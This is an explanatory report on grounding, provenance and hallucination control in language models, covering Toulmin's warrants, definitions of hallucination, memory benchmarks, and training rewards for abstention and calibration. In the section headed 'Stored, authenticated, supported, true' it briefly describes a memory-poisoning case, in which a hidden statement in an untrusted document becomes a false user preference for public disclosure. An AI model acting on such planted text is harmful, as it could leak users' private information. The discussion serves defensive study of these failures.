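# Grounding and state tracking for language model outputs: warrants, provenance and hallucination control

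## What it means for a claim to be grounded

A large language model is a program that writes text one small piece at a time by predicting what is likely to come next. It learns to do this from very large collections of writing, and its text is usually fluent whether or not it is correct. Grounding means tying the model's claims to evidence that a person or another program can inspect, such as a document, a database entry or a calculation. State tracking is the related task of keeping a record of what is currently true as the facts change over a long piece of work.

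Both tasks grew in importance when developers began letting models keep their own records. An assistant that works on a project for weeks may not be able to fit every email and file in its context, so it writes notes, and later it (or another model) reads the notes instead of the originals. Such notes, along with memories, documents and ledgers, make up the system's *maintained state*, which is text that a model writes and that later steps read as fact. This saves a great deal of rereading, but a model reading the notes may not be able to tell a guess from a finding.

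### A planning record with four claims

Consider an assistant that helps to organise a conference and keeps a planning record with four entries.

| | Entry | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | The hall seats 120. | An email from the venue |
| C2 | 85 people have registered. | An export from the registration system |
| C3 | The hall can seat everyone who has registered. | An inference from C1 and C2 |
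| C4 | The organiser wants vegetarian catering. | A guess by the model |

The right-hand column is a simple form of *provenance*, the record of where a claim came from and which steps produced it. A plain text note has no such column, so the four lines look equally well supported, and a second model assigned to book a caterer will order based on C4.

Each entry is a *claim*, meaning a statement that someone can judge true or false without the surrounding text. "It seats 120" does not qualify, because "it" depends on an earlier sentence, and C2 is safe to reuse only if the date of the export is kept with it. A claim also includes its hedges. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, warn against changing "X is likely true" to "X is true" when splitting a text into claims for checking. If the model had written that the organiser *may* want vegetarian catering,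 the claim would have been much weaker, and a later summary that dropped the "may" would have turned it into C4.

A claim also has a *standing*, which records whether it is currently proposed, accepted, contested, retracted or superseded. C1 and C2 can reasonably be marked accepted. C4 should be marked only as proposed until someone asks the organiser. If the venue writes next month with a new figure, the new claim supersedes C1, and C3 needs rechecking because it depends on C1.

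### Warrant, in Toulmin, in Dewey and here

A *warrant* is the recorded evidence and reasoning that entitle a system to store or state a claim. The warrant for C1 is the email and the assumption that a venue knows the size of its own hall. The warrant for C3 is C1, C2 and the arithmetic showing that 35 seats are left over, while C4 has no warrant.

The word "warrant" has an older and narrower sense, which comes from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's *The Uses of Argument* (1958). When someone challenges an assertion by asking "What have you got to go on?", the speaker answers with facts, which Toulmin called data. The challenger can accept all of those facts and still ask "How do you get there?" To answer that, the speaker needs a warrant, which is a general rule that licenses the step from data of that kind to a claim of that kind, rather than more facts. In Toulmin's example, the claim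 is that Harry is a British subject, the datum is that Harry was born in Bermuda, and the warrant is that a man born in Bermuda will be a British subject. Toulmin compared the difference between data and warrants to the courts' distinction between questions of fact and questions of law. He added that some warrants license a conclusion outright, while others license it only "presumably", subject to exceptions.

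In this layout, C1 and C2 are the data for C3, and the warrant is the rule that a hall with at least as many seats as registered people can seat them all. The rule has exceptions that are not in the record. If the organiser sets aside 40 seats for speakers and staff, 80 remain for 85 people, and C3 is wrong even though C1 and C2 are correct.

Hitchcock (2002), in *Toulmin's Warrants*, argues that a conclusion follows *from* the data *in accordance with* the warrant, so the warrant is not a premise, even a hidden one. Critics had objected that nobody can reliably tell warrants from premises in practice. Hitchcock tried to do so for 50 arguments, sampled at random from the books in a university library, and had no difficulty with 49.

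This report uses the word more broadly than Toulmin does, to cover the data, the rule and any recorded intermediate steps. It does so because a system deciding whether C3 may enter the record needs both the email and the arithmetic, and a fault in either is enough to reject the claim. Toulmin's two questions still help to find the fault, by separating bad data, such as an export from the wrong event, from a bad step, such as forgetting the staff seats.

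The other ancestor is the American pragmatist John Dewey, who described the goal of inquiry as "warranted assertibility" in his *Logic* of 1938. He used the term in place of both "truth" and "knowledge" because he thought those words had gathered too much philosophical baggage, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Pragmatic Theory of Truth* (2019). *Warranted Assertibility* briefly defines a warranted assertion as one that is adequately justified for the circumstances in which someone makes it, both by the evidence behind it and by the reliability of the guidance it gives. The philosopher W. V. Quine complained that Dewey's plan was "simply to avoid the truth predicate and limp along with warranted belief".

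Dewey's standard of warrant is the workable one for software that keeps records, because a program can inspect a venue's email about a hall but not the hall itself. Quine's complaint still has force, since whether the hall seats 120 people does not depend on what the venue wrote. A claim is *supported* when it has a warrant that meets the system's rules, whether or not it is true.

### Two kinds of hallucination

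*Hallucination* is model output that is presented as fact but is false or unsupported by the source it should follow. This definition combines two failures that researchers encountered in different tasks.

In machine translation and summarisation, the model works from a source text, and the failure is to depart from that text. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) asked trained annotators to mark whatever was unsupported by the source in summaries of 500 BBC news articles. Each article had five one-sentence summaries, four from software and one by a journalist. The annotators found unsupported material in more than 70% of summaries, and over 90% of what the summaries had brought in from outside the article was wrong. Those systems are long obsolete, so the rates tell us little about current models, but the study's distinction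 between being supported by the source and being true has lasted better. For example, one summary mentioned the "2016" London mayoral election, and the year was right although the article never gave it. Maynez and colleagues called this a "factual hallucination", meaning one that happens to be true. Unfortunately, many later writers use the phrase to mean nearly the opposite.

*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) adopted the same split, with *faithfulness* for consistency with the source and *factuality* for agreement with world knowledge. General-purpose chatbots often answer without a source text, so after they arrived, the usual test became whether the output was true of the world. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) therefore named two main types. A factual hallucination conflicts with real-world facts or has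 no verifiable basis in them, as when a model credits Thomas Edison with the first practical telephone. A faithfulness hallucination departs from the user's instructions or the given text, or contradicts itself. In one example, the text puts the source of the Nile in the Great Lakes region of central Africa, but the model's summary puts it in "mountain ranges". Below, "factual hallucination" means output that is false about the world, and "faithfulness hallucination" means output that the given source does not support.

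The conference record illustrates the difference between being faithful to a source and being correct. Suppose builders have refitted the hall, which now seats 100, but the venue's email still lists 120. An assistant that summarises the email as "the hall seats 120" is faithful to it but wrong about the hall. If the assistant wrote "100" instead, perhaps by luck, it would be correct but unfaithful to the email. Any program that has the email can detect that "100" doesn't match it, but detecting that "120" is wrong takes evidence from outside the record, such as a phone call to the venue.

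Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, a benchmark from Meta, criticise Huang and colleagues for calling both hallucination. They reserve the term for output inconsistent with the model's input or its training data, and treat factuality as a separate problem. Suppose a model's training data ends in September 2023 and, after the Paris Games, it answers that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. The answer is wrong, but Bang and colleagues don't count it as a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. Conversely, if a document puts the 2024 Games on Mars and the user asks where they took place *according to the document*, "Paris" is correct about the world but still a hallucination. They argue for separating the two problems because the remedies differ. *Abstention*, which means declining to answer or saying that the answer is not known, prevents hallucination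 without adding any knowledge, whereas looking up documents adds knowledge.

Liu and colleagues trace disputes over whether an output is a hallucination to unstated choices. Suppose a model is given a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and, when asked where Holmes lives, replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher in summarisation may call that a hallucination, and a researcher in general question answering may not. The verdict depends on a *reference world* (what counts as true), a *view* (which part of that world the model can see) and a *conflict policy* (which source takes precedence when two conflict). Once an evaluator has fixed these, each claim in an output is classed as true, false or unknown, and the output counts as a hallucination if at least one claim is false.

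This approach is useful and settles most cases in the planning record, but it is too lenient on C4. Nothing in the correspondence contradicts the guess about catering, so its value is "unknown", which Liu and colleagues do not automatically count as hallucination. Yet C4 can do harm because it was entered as fact without support. The definition used here therefore keeps the older test from summarisation, under which lack of support is enough to count a claim as hallucination.

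### Errors in storing and errors in answering

The two kinds of hallucination describe what an error conflicts with, but in a system with memory it also matters when the error happened. *HaluMem* (Chen, Niu and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for the memory systems of AI agents, which are models that act over many steps. It separates *memory hallucinations*, which arise while a system stores, updates or retrieves information, from *generation hallucinations*, which arise while the model writes its answer. In one example, the assistant wrongly recalls that a user's friends are called Linda and Mark. The user then mentions "Linda and Joseph", but the memory system stores Mark. In another, the user has announced a promotion to Senior Researcher, but the system later gives the job title as Lead Research Scientist.

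C4 is an error in storing. If the record correctly holds 120 and the assistant tells the organiser 150, the error is in answering. A test that checks only the final reply cannot tell the two apart, but their later effects differ. The wrong reply about the hall may do damage once and disappear with the conversation, while C4 comes back whenever a later step reads the record. An answering error can also become a storing error, as it did with Mark, where the assistant's own mistake ended up in memory. In *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025) find that errors can also arise in an agent's reasoning, actions, perception and messages to other agents, and can accumulate from step to step.

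### Stored, authenticated, supported, true

Much of the trouble with maintained state comes from treating one good property of a claim as proof of another. *Stored Is Not Supported* (He and Yu, 2026), a design for agents whose memory persists between sessions, lists several inferences that fail. A claim may be false even if the system has admitted it to its store, its source is authentic, or it has adequate support, and an unsupported claim may be true. The planning record contains an example of each failed inference.

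C4 is merely *stored*. Its presence in the record proves only that some step wrote it there. He and Yu describe a worse case, in which an untrusted document contains a hidden statement that the user prefers public disclosure. A routine that condenses the agent's memories turns this statement into an entry in the user's profile. In a later session, the agent says, "You asked me to share this information publicly."

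A source is *authenticated* when the system has verified who sent it, for instance by a cryptographic signature. Suppose the organiser sends a signed email to ask what vegetarian catering would cost, and the model files C4 with a link to that email. The link and signature are genuine, but asking what something costs does not establish a wish for it, so C4 remains unsupported. A checker that verified only the email's origin would still accept C4, because it would not apply Toulmin's second question, how one gets from the email to the claim.

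C1 is *supported*, at least under a rule that accepts a venue's own statement of its capacity, though a stricter system might require the signed contract. After the refit, C1 is also false. Three notes that all trace back to the venue's one email are one piece of evidence, and He and Yu call counting them as three false corroboration. C3 now rests on a false premise but is still *true*, because 85 people fit into 100 seats. At 101 registrations it becomes false, while the record still shows 19 seats to spare.

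Finally, C4 would be true but unsupported if the organiser does want vegetarian catering. A system that finds no evidence for C4 should therefore answer that it does not know whether the organiser wants vegetarian catering, not that the organiser does not want it.

### Four points of control

A system can address these gaps at four points. First, when the system stores a claim, an *admission check* tests it before it enters maintained state. Such a check could have kept C4 out or admitted it only as proposed. He and Yu's design does something similar by giving every claim a type that reflects its origin. Second, the system can record the claim's origin, without which nobody can later trace C3 to the venue's email. Third, the system can revise claims, which is the subject of an older line of AI research called truth maintenance. When the venue corrects its figure, the system has to find every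 claim that depended on the old one. Fourth, when the system states a claim, a *release check* tests it before it reaches a user or another system. This check is necessary even when the record has no errors, because a model that has just read "120" can still write "150".

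## Why language models guess, and how training can reduce it

The guess about vegetarian catering (C4) is a typical failure of language models. The model had no information on the point and could have left the line blank, but it wrote something plausible. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) traces such guesses to two stages of training. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict text from a very large collection of writing, which yields a *base model*. In *post-training*, developers adjust the base model to follow instructions and give better answers. Kalai and colleagues argue that pretraining produces errors even if every statement in the collection is true, and that many of them survive post-training because the usual tests reward guessing. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026)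 revises the argument and adds experiments.

### From judging text to writing it

The mathematical part of the argument compares writing a statement with an easier task, judging whether a finished statement is valid. A model that wrote only valid statements would have to give them higher probabilities than invalid ones, so anyone could use its probabilities to tell the two apart. Therefore, if nothing in the training data separates valid statements from invalid ones, the model will write some invalid ones.

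We can divide a finite set of plausible texts into valid texts, V, and errors, E. The training text follows a probability distribution p, which gives errors zero probability. The base model is a distribution p̂ that approximates p. Its error rate, err, is the probability that a text it generates is in E.

Now set up a test of judgement. Half of its items are valid texts that follow p, and the other half are errors picked uniformly at random from E. The model's own probabilities can serve as the judge: label a text valid if p̂ gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of errors, and invalid otherwise. If m is the share of items that this judge mislabels, then

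err ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V|/|E| is the number of valid texts divided by the number of errors, which is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right. The calibration gap, δ, is measured on the texts to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives those texts and their share of the training text.

The proof treats the judge's two kinds of mistake separately. The judge accepts an error when the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|. That error appears in the test with probability 1/(2|E|), so it adds at least twice as much to err as to m. The judge rejects a valid text when its probability falls below the threshold. The total probability the model gives to texts below the threshold must be within δ of their total probability in real text. Each valid text there has probability at most 1/|E|, so together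 they have at most |V|/|E|, and the remaining probability must go to errors.

A birthday example shows how tight the bound can be. Suppose the model has no information about a person's birthday and spreads its probability evenly over 365 dates. Each date gets 1/365, just under the threshold of 1/364, so the judge rejects all of them. Its only mistake is rejecting the correct date, which makes up half of the test, so m = 1/2. No date lies above the threshold, so δ = 0. The bound is therefore 1 − 1/364 and the model's actual error rate is 364/365, both about 99.7%.

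The bound is useful only if δ is small, and Kalai and colleagues give a simple reason to expect this after pretraining. The standard training objective penalises a model for giving low probability to text that occurs. If the group above the threshold had too much or too little probability overall, scaling the group up or down would improve the objective. By the time training settles, it has already made this easy improvement.

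A judge can also fail because the model is the wrong kind for the task, a problem that more training facts would not fix. Language models of the 1980s and 1990s often predicted each word from the previous two, so after "completely out of" they could not tell whether "her mind" or "his mind" should follow. Over a matched pair of such sentences, they had to be wrong at least half the time. In a more recent example, Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3 in ten separate trials when asked how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", while a related model that first spelled out the word got the right answer, 1.

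### Facts that appear once

Birthdays are different, because knowing a thousand of them does not help with the next. Kalai and colleagues call such facts arbitrary and model them as follows. Each question has one correct answer, which chance picks from a fixed list independently of every other question. The training data consist of N examples, each of which pairs a question with either its correct answer or an abstention. A question is a *singleton* if its answer appears exactly once in the data, and the *singleton rate*, sr, is the number of singletons divided by N. Then, with a probability of at least 99%, any learning method produces a model with

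err ≥ sr − 2/|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where |E_c| is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question has (364 for a birthday) and ln is the natural logarithm.

The link between singletons and errors comes from an estimator that Alan Turing devised for how likely the next observation is to be something new. If we remove one example at random from the data, its answer will be missing from the rest exactly when the example was a singleton. The singleton rate therefore estimates how often a new question will concern a fact that the model has never seen. The predicted errors fall mostly on these unseen facts, not on the singletons, all of which the model may recall perfectly.

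Suppose the data contain a billion examples about birthdays and 20% of them are singletons. The term 2/|E_c| subtracts 0.55 percentage points and the term with N subtracts another 0.50, so a perfectly calibrated base model would get at least 18.9% of birthday questions wrong. Kalai and colleagues also prove that an efficient method exists whose error rate is at most sr − sr/(|E_c| + 1) + 13/√N, where |E_c| is now the largest number of wrong answers. In this example that is just under 20%, about one percentage point above the lower bound. Their summary, that 20% of facts appearing once means errors on at least 20%, is a fair approximation for data on this scale. With a million examples, the lower bound drops to 7.7%.

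The theory fits the observation that models rarely get national capitals or Einstein's birthday wrong, since such facts appear many times in the training data. It fits references to books and articles less well. Publications are usually mentioned in several places, so their singleton rate should be low, yet models have been notorious for inventing references. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does. The theorem sets only a minimum error rate, so these errors don't contradict it, but they do mean that the singleton rate alone can't predict a model's error rate. The theorem also assumes that models train on questions and answers, and that users later ask the same kind of questions. Kalai and colleagues concede that this is unrealistic, and expect more errors where the assumption fails.

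### Is hallucination inevitable?

Kalai and colleagues argue that these theorems do not prove that language models will always hallucinate, and they give a counterexample. A program could answer questions using a calculator and a database of questions and answers, and reply "I don't know" to everything else. This would be a very limited language model, but it would never state a falsehood as long as the database was correct.

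The bound does not constrain this program because its δ is large. In the unknown birthday example, suppose that the training text always gives a date and the model always replies "I don't know". This reply is then the only text above the threshold. The model gives it a probability of 1 and the training text gives it 0, so δ = 1. The bound becomes 1 − 2/364 − 1, which is below zero and rules nothing out. The theorem therefore shows that a model cannot both imitate the statistics of its training text and avoid errors on facts it has no way to learn, but post-training does not have to preserve that imitation.

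Other arguments that hallucination is inevitable have similar conditions. Kalai and colleagues cite proofs by Jon Kleinberg and Sendhil Mullainathan, and by Alkis Kalavasis and colleagues, that for broad classes of languages, a model that generalises beyond its training data must either produce some invalid outputs or fail to produce the full range of valid ones. A model that abstains leaves out some valid outputs to avoid invalid ones. Another argument is that no program can quickly solve an intractable problem, such as recovering a message from strong encryption without the key, so a model will sometimes give a wrong answer unless it is allowed to reply "I don't know".

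Abstaining reduces *coverage*, the share of questions that a system answers. A model that declines every question makes no errors but is useless, so the possibility of zero errors is not very informative by itself. None of the theorems establishes how much coverage a model must give up in practice to avoid most of its errors. That depends on how well the model can recognise which of its answers are likely to be wrong.

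### Errors about facts the model knows

Teaching a model to notice missing facts would not prevent any errors it makes when it has the facts. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Hu, Tong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models make such errors, using 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists. Each question gives a short biography that broadly fits both people, adds one fact that rules out one of them, and asks which scientist it describes. A simplified example asks whether Enrico Fermi or Albert Einstein is the physicist who made major contributions but "did not formulate the theory of special relativity". The correct answer is Fermi, but a model may pick Einstein because he is so closely associated with special relativity.

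Two separate questions checked whether the model knew the deciding facts about each candidate. None of the models could search the web.

| Model | Errors, low reasoning | Errors, high reasoning | Share of errors with both facts known, low | Share of errors with both facts known, high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.9% | 6.2% | 60.7% | 36.3% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 37.2% | 10.6% | 55.1% | 45.3% |
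| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.5% | 3.1% | 78.1% | 80.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 11.8% | 10.3% | 57.6% | 53.0% |

In most settings, more than half of the errors came from models that had answered both separate questions correctly. Errors with both facts missing never exceeded 5.5% of the total. More reasoning helped Claude and DeepSeek a lot but barely helped the other two. When the prompt included full profiles of both scientists, the highest error rate was 3.4%, and six of the eight settings had no errors. Gemini was used to help write the questions, so its lead over the others may be partly an artefact.

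Hu and colleagues explain the errors by competition between learned associations. In their model, the odds of the tempting answer against the correct one grow with the relative frequency of its association in pretraining. The theorem behind this assumes that the prompt does not change the balance between the two associations, which comes close to assuming the conclusion. Hu and colleagues also could not measure the frequencies, because the companies' training data were not available. A simple preference for the more familiar name does not explain the errors, because models erred less often when the wrong candidate was the more famous one. This held in every setting; GPT-5.2 with high reasoning, for example, had an error rate of 8.2% on those questions and 13.5% on the rest. Hu and colleagues conclude that the errors come from specific links between a person and an award, institution or field.

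The same pattern appears in everyday choices. When asked whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, many models recommend walking, even though the car must be there to be washed. On 500 two-option questions of this kind, error rates ranged from 3.6% for Gemini to 36.4% for DeepSeek.

All of this evidence is about behaviour. Hu and colleagues did not observe the competing associations inside the models, but they did test whether internal signals reveal such errors in a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B. Detectors that read the model's internal activations scored between 0.57 and 0.66 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Methods based on the model's uncertainty did slightly worse, at 0.53 to 0.58, because the wrong answers were often confident. A checker that compared the answer with both scientists' full profiles scored 0.99. These results suggest that remedies relying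 on signals of the model's own uncertainty would work poorly, at least for errors of this type and models of this size.

### How grading by accuracy rewards guessing

Post-training could still teach models to abstain when they have doubts. Kalai and colleagues argue that it hasn't done so more thoroughly because most tests reward guessing. These tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A guess with probability q of being right has an expected score of q, while abstaining scores 0, so guessing is better whenever q is above zero. Access to a search engine doesn't change this, since the model still gains by guessing when the search finds nothing. Of the ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty and one gave partial credit.

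Two OpenAI models illustrate the effect. Kalai and colleagues report that GPT-5-mini answered 16.0% of 4,326 short factual questions correctly and 20.8% wrongly, and declined the rest. The older o4-mini answered 20.6% correctly and 76.8% wrongly. A ranking by accuracy puts o4-mini first, although it gave nearly four times as many wrong answers. When both models were told to make their best guess, GPT-5-mini moved ahead, with 21.8% correct against 20.2%.

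This shows that the incentive exists. It is harder to say how much of the hallucination in current models the incentive causes, because nobody has changed the main tests and watched how developers respond.

The proposed remedy is to penalise errors and tell the model the size of the penalty. If a correct answer scores 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L, then an answer with probability q of being right has an expected score of q − (1 − q)L. This is above zero exactly when q is greater than L/(1 + L). Setting this threshold to a chosen confidence t gives L = t/(1 − t), the penalty that makes answering worthwhile only above t.

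| Confidence target t | Penalty t/(1 − t) | Expected score of an answer that is 80% likely to be right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | +0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | +0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −1.0 |

(The 2025 version misprints the penalty for 0.75 as 2.) A test can get the same effect by giving t points for an abstention and zero for an error. Kalai and colleagues want existing tests to state such a target in each question, because a few specialised hallucination tests cannot outweigh the many popular tests that reward guessing.

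They tried this with four models: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. As an example of a method that reduces hallucination, they had each model answer twice and abstain if its answers disagreed. Under ordinary grading, this lowered all four models' scores. Gemini's accuracy fell from 71% to 61%, although it also made fewer errors. When the question stated the scoring rule, the method improved every model's score at every penalty for wrong answers. (With no penalty, the model used its second attempt to choose the better answer and did not abstain.) Without the method, all four models scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9, so they would have done better by declining every question.

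It is less clear whether stating a penalty changes a model's behaviour much. The four models did abstain more as the target rose. But when Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 leading models about penalties of up to 100 points on school mathematics, medical and graduate science questions, the models typically abstained less than 1% of the time, with error rates above 10%. The type of question may explain the difference, since a model can detect an unfamiliar name more easily than an error in its own calculations. In both experiments, the models answered far too often when the penalty was high.

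### Rewarding abstention during training

The same scoring rule can also be applied during training. In *reinforcement learning*, a model answers many questions, a program scores each response, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The usual reward for reasoning models is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, which trains them to guess when they don't know the answer.

*TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a reward of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. By the formula above, this makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence. The training method samples several responses to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Suppose a group contains one error and one abstention. If everything except a correct answer earns −1, both responses equal the average and the model learns nothing from them. If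 abstaining earns 0, the average is −0.5, so the abstention scores above it and training encourages abstention. If the group instead contains one correct answer and one abstention, the average is +0.5 and training discourages abstention. The model learns to decline questions it usually gets wrong and to keep answering those it can get right.

The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B with access to retrieved documents, averaged over four sets of factual questions.

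| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% |
| +1 correct, −1 anything else | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% |
| +1 correct, 0 abstain, −1 wrong | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% |

With the three-value reward, the error rate was 29 percentage points lower than with the two-value reward, but the rate of correct answers was also 8 points lower. The drawback was greater where the model knew little. On the hardest set, without documents, wrong answers from a similar model, Qwen2.5-7B, fell from 76.7% to 5.3%, but the model declined 91% of the questions, and its correct answers fell from 7.9% to 3.6%.

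How often a model abstains depends on the reward for doing so. If a correct answer scores 1, an error scores −1 and an abstention scores r, answering is the better choice only when the chance of being right is above (1 + r)/2. Wei and colleagues trained with r set to −0.5, 0 and +0.5, which correspond to thresholds of 25%, 50% and 75%. On one set of questions, abstentions rose from 15.4% to 24.0% and then to 33.7%. Errors fell from 26.9% to 19.4% and then to 15.8%, while correct answers fell from 57.7% to 56.6% and then to 50.5%. Raising r from 0 to +0.5 was a poor trade on these questions, since correct answers fell by about six percentage points and errors by fewer than four. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) uses the same scheme with an adjustable r.

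Over-abstention can be much worse than this. An older approach trains a model to answer "I don't know" to questions it never gets right in many attempts. For comparison, Wei and colleagues trained the model this way on factual questions and then tested it on school mathematics. It declined 91.3% of the problems and solved 2.4%, while the original model had solved 83.0%. It had apparently learned to decline questions in general. The model they trained with the three-value reward solved 84.6% of the same problems.

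Mohamadi and colleagues varied the penalty for a wrong answer instead, with rewards of +1 for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −λ for a wrong answer. Answering is worthwhile when the model's chance of being correct exceeds λ/(1 + λ), the same threshold as in the confidence targets. On logic puzzles, a small model trained with λ = 0 gave wrong answers about 15% of the time. With λ between 1 and 5, errors fell below 2%, and the model declined 5–10% of the easy puzzles and 60–95% of the hard ones. With λ = 20, it learned to decline everything. With λ = 10, it declined 97% of the easy puzzles at one stage of training, but later declined only about 10%.

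Results from a larger model on competition mathematics show more clearly how many correct answers are lost when a model learns to abstain. With λ = 1, errors fell from 11.4% to 6.25%, and correct answers fell only from about 88.6% to 87.6%. With λ = 10, errors fell to 2.75%, but the model declined 34% of the problems and its correct answers dropped to about 63%. Roughly three quarters of the problems it declined were ones that the λ = 0 model would have solved. This is consistent with the reward, because with a penalty of 10, answering is worthwhile only if the answer is at least 91% likely to be right. Whether the model abstains too much depends on how harmful an error is in the application.

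Mohamadi and colleagues recover some coverage by passing each declined question to a model with a lower penalty. On the mathematics problems, the full sequence of five models answered 90.0% correctly, with an average of 1.58 attempts per problem. But errors rose again to 10.0%, close to where they had started, because the last model never abstains. Leaving that model out gave 88.5% correct and 6.9% wrong.

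A single model that adjusts to a stated penalty would be more convenient than five separate models, and Kalai and colleagues' confidence targets require one. Mohamadi and colleagues tried to train such a model by varying λ and including its value in the prompt. Its abstention rate changed by only 8 percentage points across the range of penalties, compared with 34 points for the separately trained models.

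### Rewarding honest confidence

Another option is to have the model answer every question and state how likely it is to be right. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, train models to do this with a reward based on the *Brier score*, which weather forecasters have used since 1950 to grade probabilities. Let a be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and let c be the model's stated confidence. The reward is

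R = a − (c − a)²

The first term rewards a correct answer. The second subtracts the Brier score, the squared gap between the confidence and the outcome. At a confidence of 0.9, a correct answer scores 0.99 and a wrong answer scores −0.81. A wrong answer with a confidence of 0.1 scores only −0.01.

Damani and colleagues prove that the best strategy is to give the answer most likely to be right and to state its true probability. If an answer has probability q of being right and the model states a probability of c, the expected reward is q − q(1 − c)² − (1 − q)c². For a given answer, this is highest when c = q, where it equals q². Because q² increases with q, the model gets the highest expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

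The reward needs both the correctness term and the Brier term. With the Brier term alone, the expected reward at honest confidence is −q(1 − q), which reaches its maximum of 0 when q = 0. A model could then get a perfect score by giving answers it knows are wrong and stating zero confidence in them. Replacing the Brier score with the logarithmic score, another standard way to grade forecasts, causes a similar problem even if the reward for correctness stays. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, stated with honest confidence, would receive 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the 0 for a deliberate error stated with zero confidence.

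In the main experiment, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that require combining two paragraphs, and removed one or both paragraphs from two thirds of the examples. They measured *calibration error*, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy. Ordinary training with a reward for correctness gave 63.0% accuracy and a calibration error of 0.37. With the Brier term, accuracy was 62.1% and calibration error was 0.03. Asking the ordinarily trained model to reason about its uncertainty only reduced the calibration error to 0.34.

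The improvement carried over only partly to other subjects. On six other sets of questions, the calibration error was 0.40 for the base model, 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.21 after training with the Brier term. An error of 0.21 is still large, because a model with that average gap between confidence and accuracy might state 80% confidence in answers that are right only 59% of the time. The trained models also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question.

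Work in 2026 has kept this approach but changed the details. *RL-ARC* (2026) starts from the same combination of correctness and Brier score and adds a confidence signal for the reasoning. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) replaces the Brier score with a target based on entropy, a measure of how widely a set of probabilities is spread. Its baseline uses the Brier score without the correctness term, so the comparison doesn't test Damani and colleagues' full reward.

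A system can turn a stated confidence into an abstention by declining to answer whenever the confidence is below the target t. On the mathematics problems, Mohamadi and colleagues compared this with their own method, which trains the model directly to abstain. The two did equally well when errors carried no penalty, but direct training did better when errors were penalized, especially when the penalty was high. Stated confidence is more flexible, because one model can serve any target and a system can choose the target after the model has answered.

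That is useful for maintained state. If the assistant had stored C4 with a confidence of 0.3, a later step could have ignored the claim when ordering food for 85 people but used it when deciding what to ask the organiser. The number would still not have been a warrant, because it only summarises how often the model is right about claims of this sort and gives a later reader no email or calculation to check.

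## How errors enter and build up in records that models keep

A false claim can enter a model's records in at least five ways. The assistant that keeps the conference record could misread the venue's email, store a guess as fact (as it did with C4), miss a later correction, garble C1 while editing a different line, or record that it had checked the hall's contract when it had never opened the file. In later steps, the model may copy the claim, build on it, or keep it even after seeing evidence against it.

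### Misreadings, guesses and missed updates

HaluMem, the benchmark for memory systems by Chen and colleagues, includes examples of a misreading and a missed update. In the first, a user says that a new fascination with parrots has made them reconsider their old dislike of the birds, but the system stores "Dislikes parrots". In the second, the system has recorded that the user's health improved to "Good", and it does not update the record when the user later reports that their health has worsened to "Poor".

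*Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026) documents guesses recorded as fact in an autobiography that a language model wrote in 2025 from very little material. To see whether newer models do better, the study gave GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 the original inputs for 60 of the days: a prompt with sample entries and one quotation for each day. Both models' entries failed verification on all 60 days. The raters, who worked from excerpts of the person's documented history, marked no entry as contradicted. As with C4, the entries failed because nothing supported them.

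HaluMem also measures how often such errors happen. Its synthetic conversations involve 20 invented users whose careers, health and tastes change over the years. The standard version has about 30,000 rounds of dialogue, with some 160,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) per user, and labels about 15,000 facts that a memory system should store. Chen and colleagues feed the sessions to each system in order. Along the way, they compare what the system has stored with the labels, check whether changed facts have replaced old ones, and ask questions that the system must answer from memory. GPT-4o wrote the answers and judged the results.

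| System | Facts stored | Accuracy of what it stored | Updates applied | Updates missed | Answers correct | Answers wrong | Not answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemOS | 74.1% | 59.6% | 62.1% | 37.5% | 67.2% | 15.2% | 17.6% |
| Zep | – | – | 47.3% | 52.3% | 55.5% | 21.9% | 22.6% |
| Mem0-Graph | 43.3% | 61.9% | 24.5% | 75.2% | 54.7% | 19.3% | 26.1% |
| Supermemory | 41.5% | 60.8% | 16.4% | 82.5% | 54.1% | 22.2% | 23.7% |
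| Mem0 | 42.9% | 60.9% | 25.5% | 74.0% | 53.0% | 19.2% | 27.8% |
| Memobase | 14.6% | 32.3% | 5.2% | 94.3% | 35.3% | 30.0% | 34.7% |

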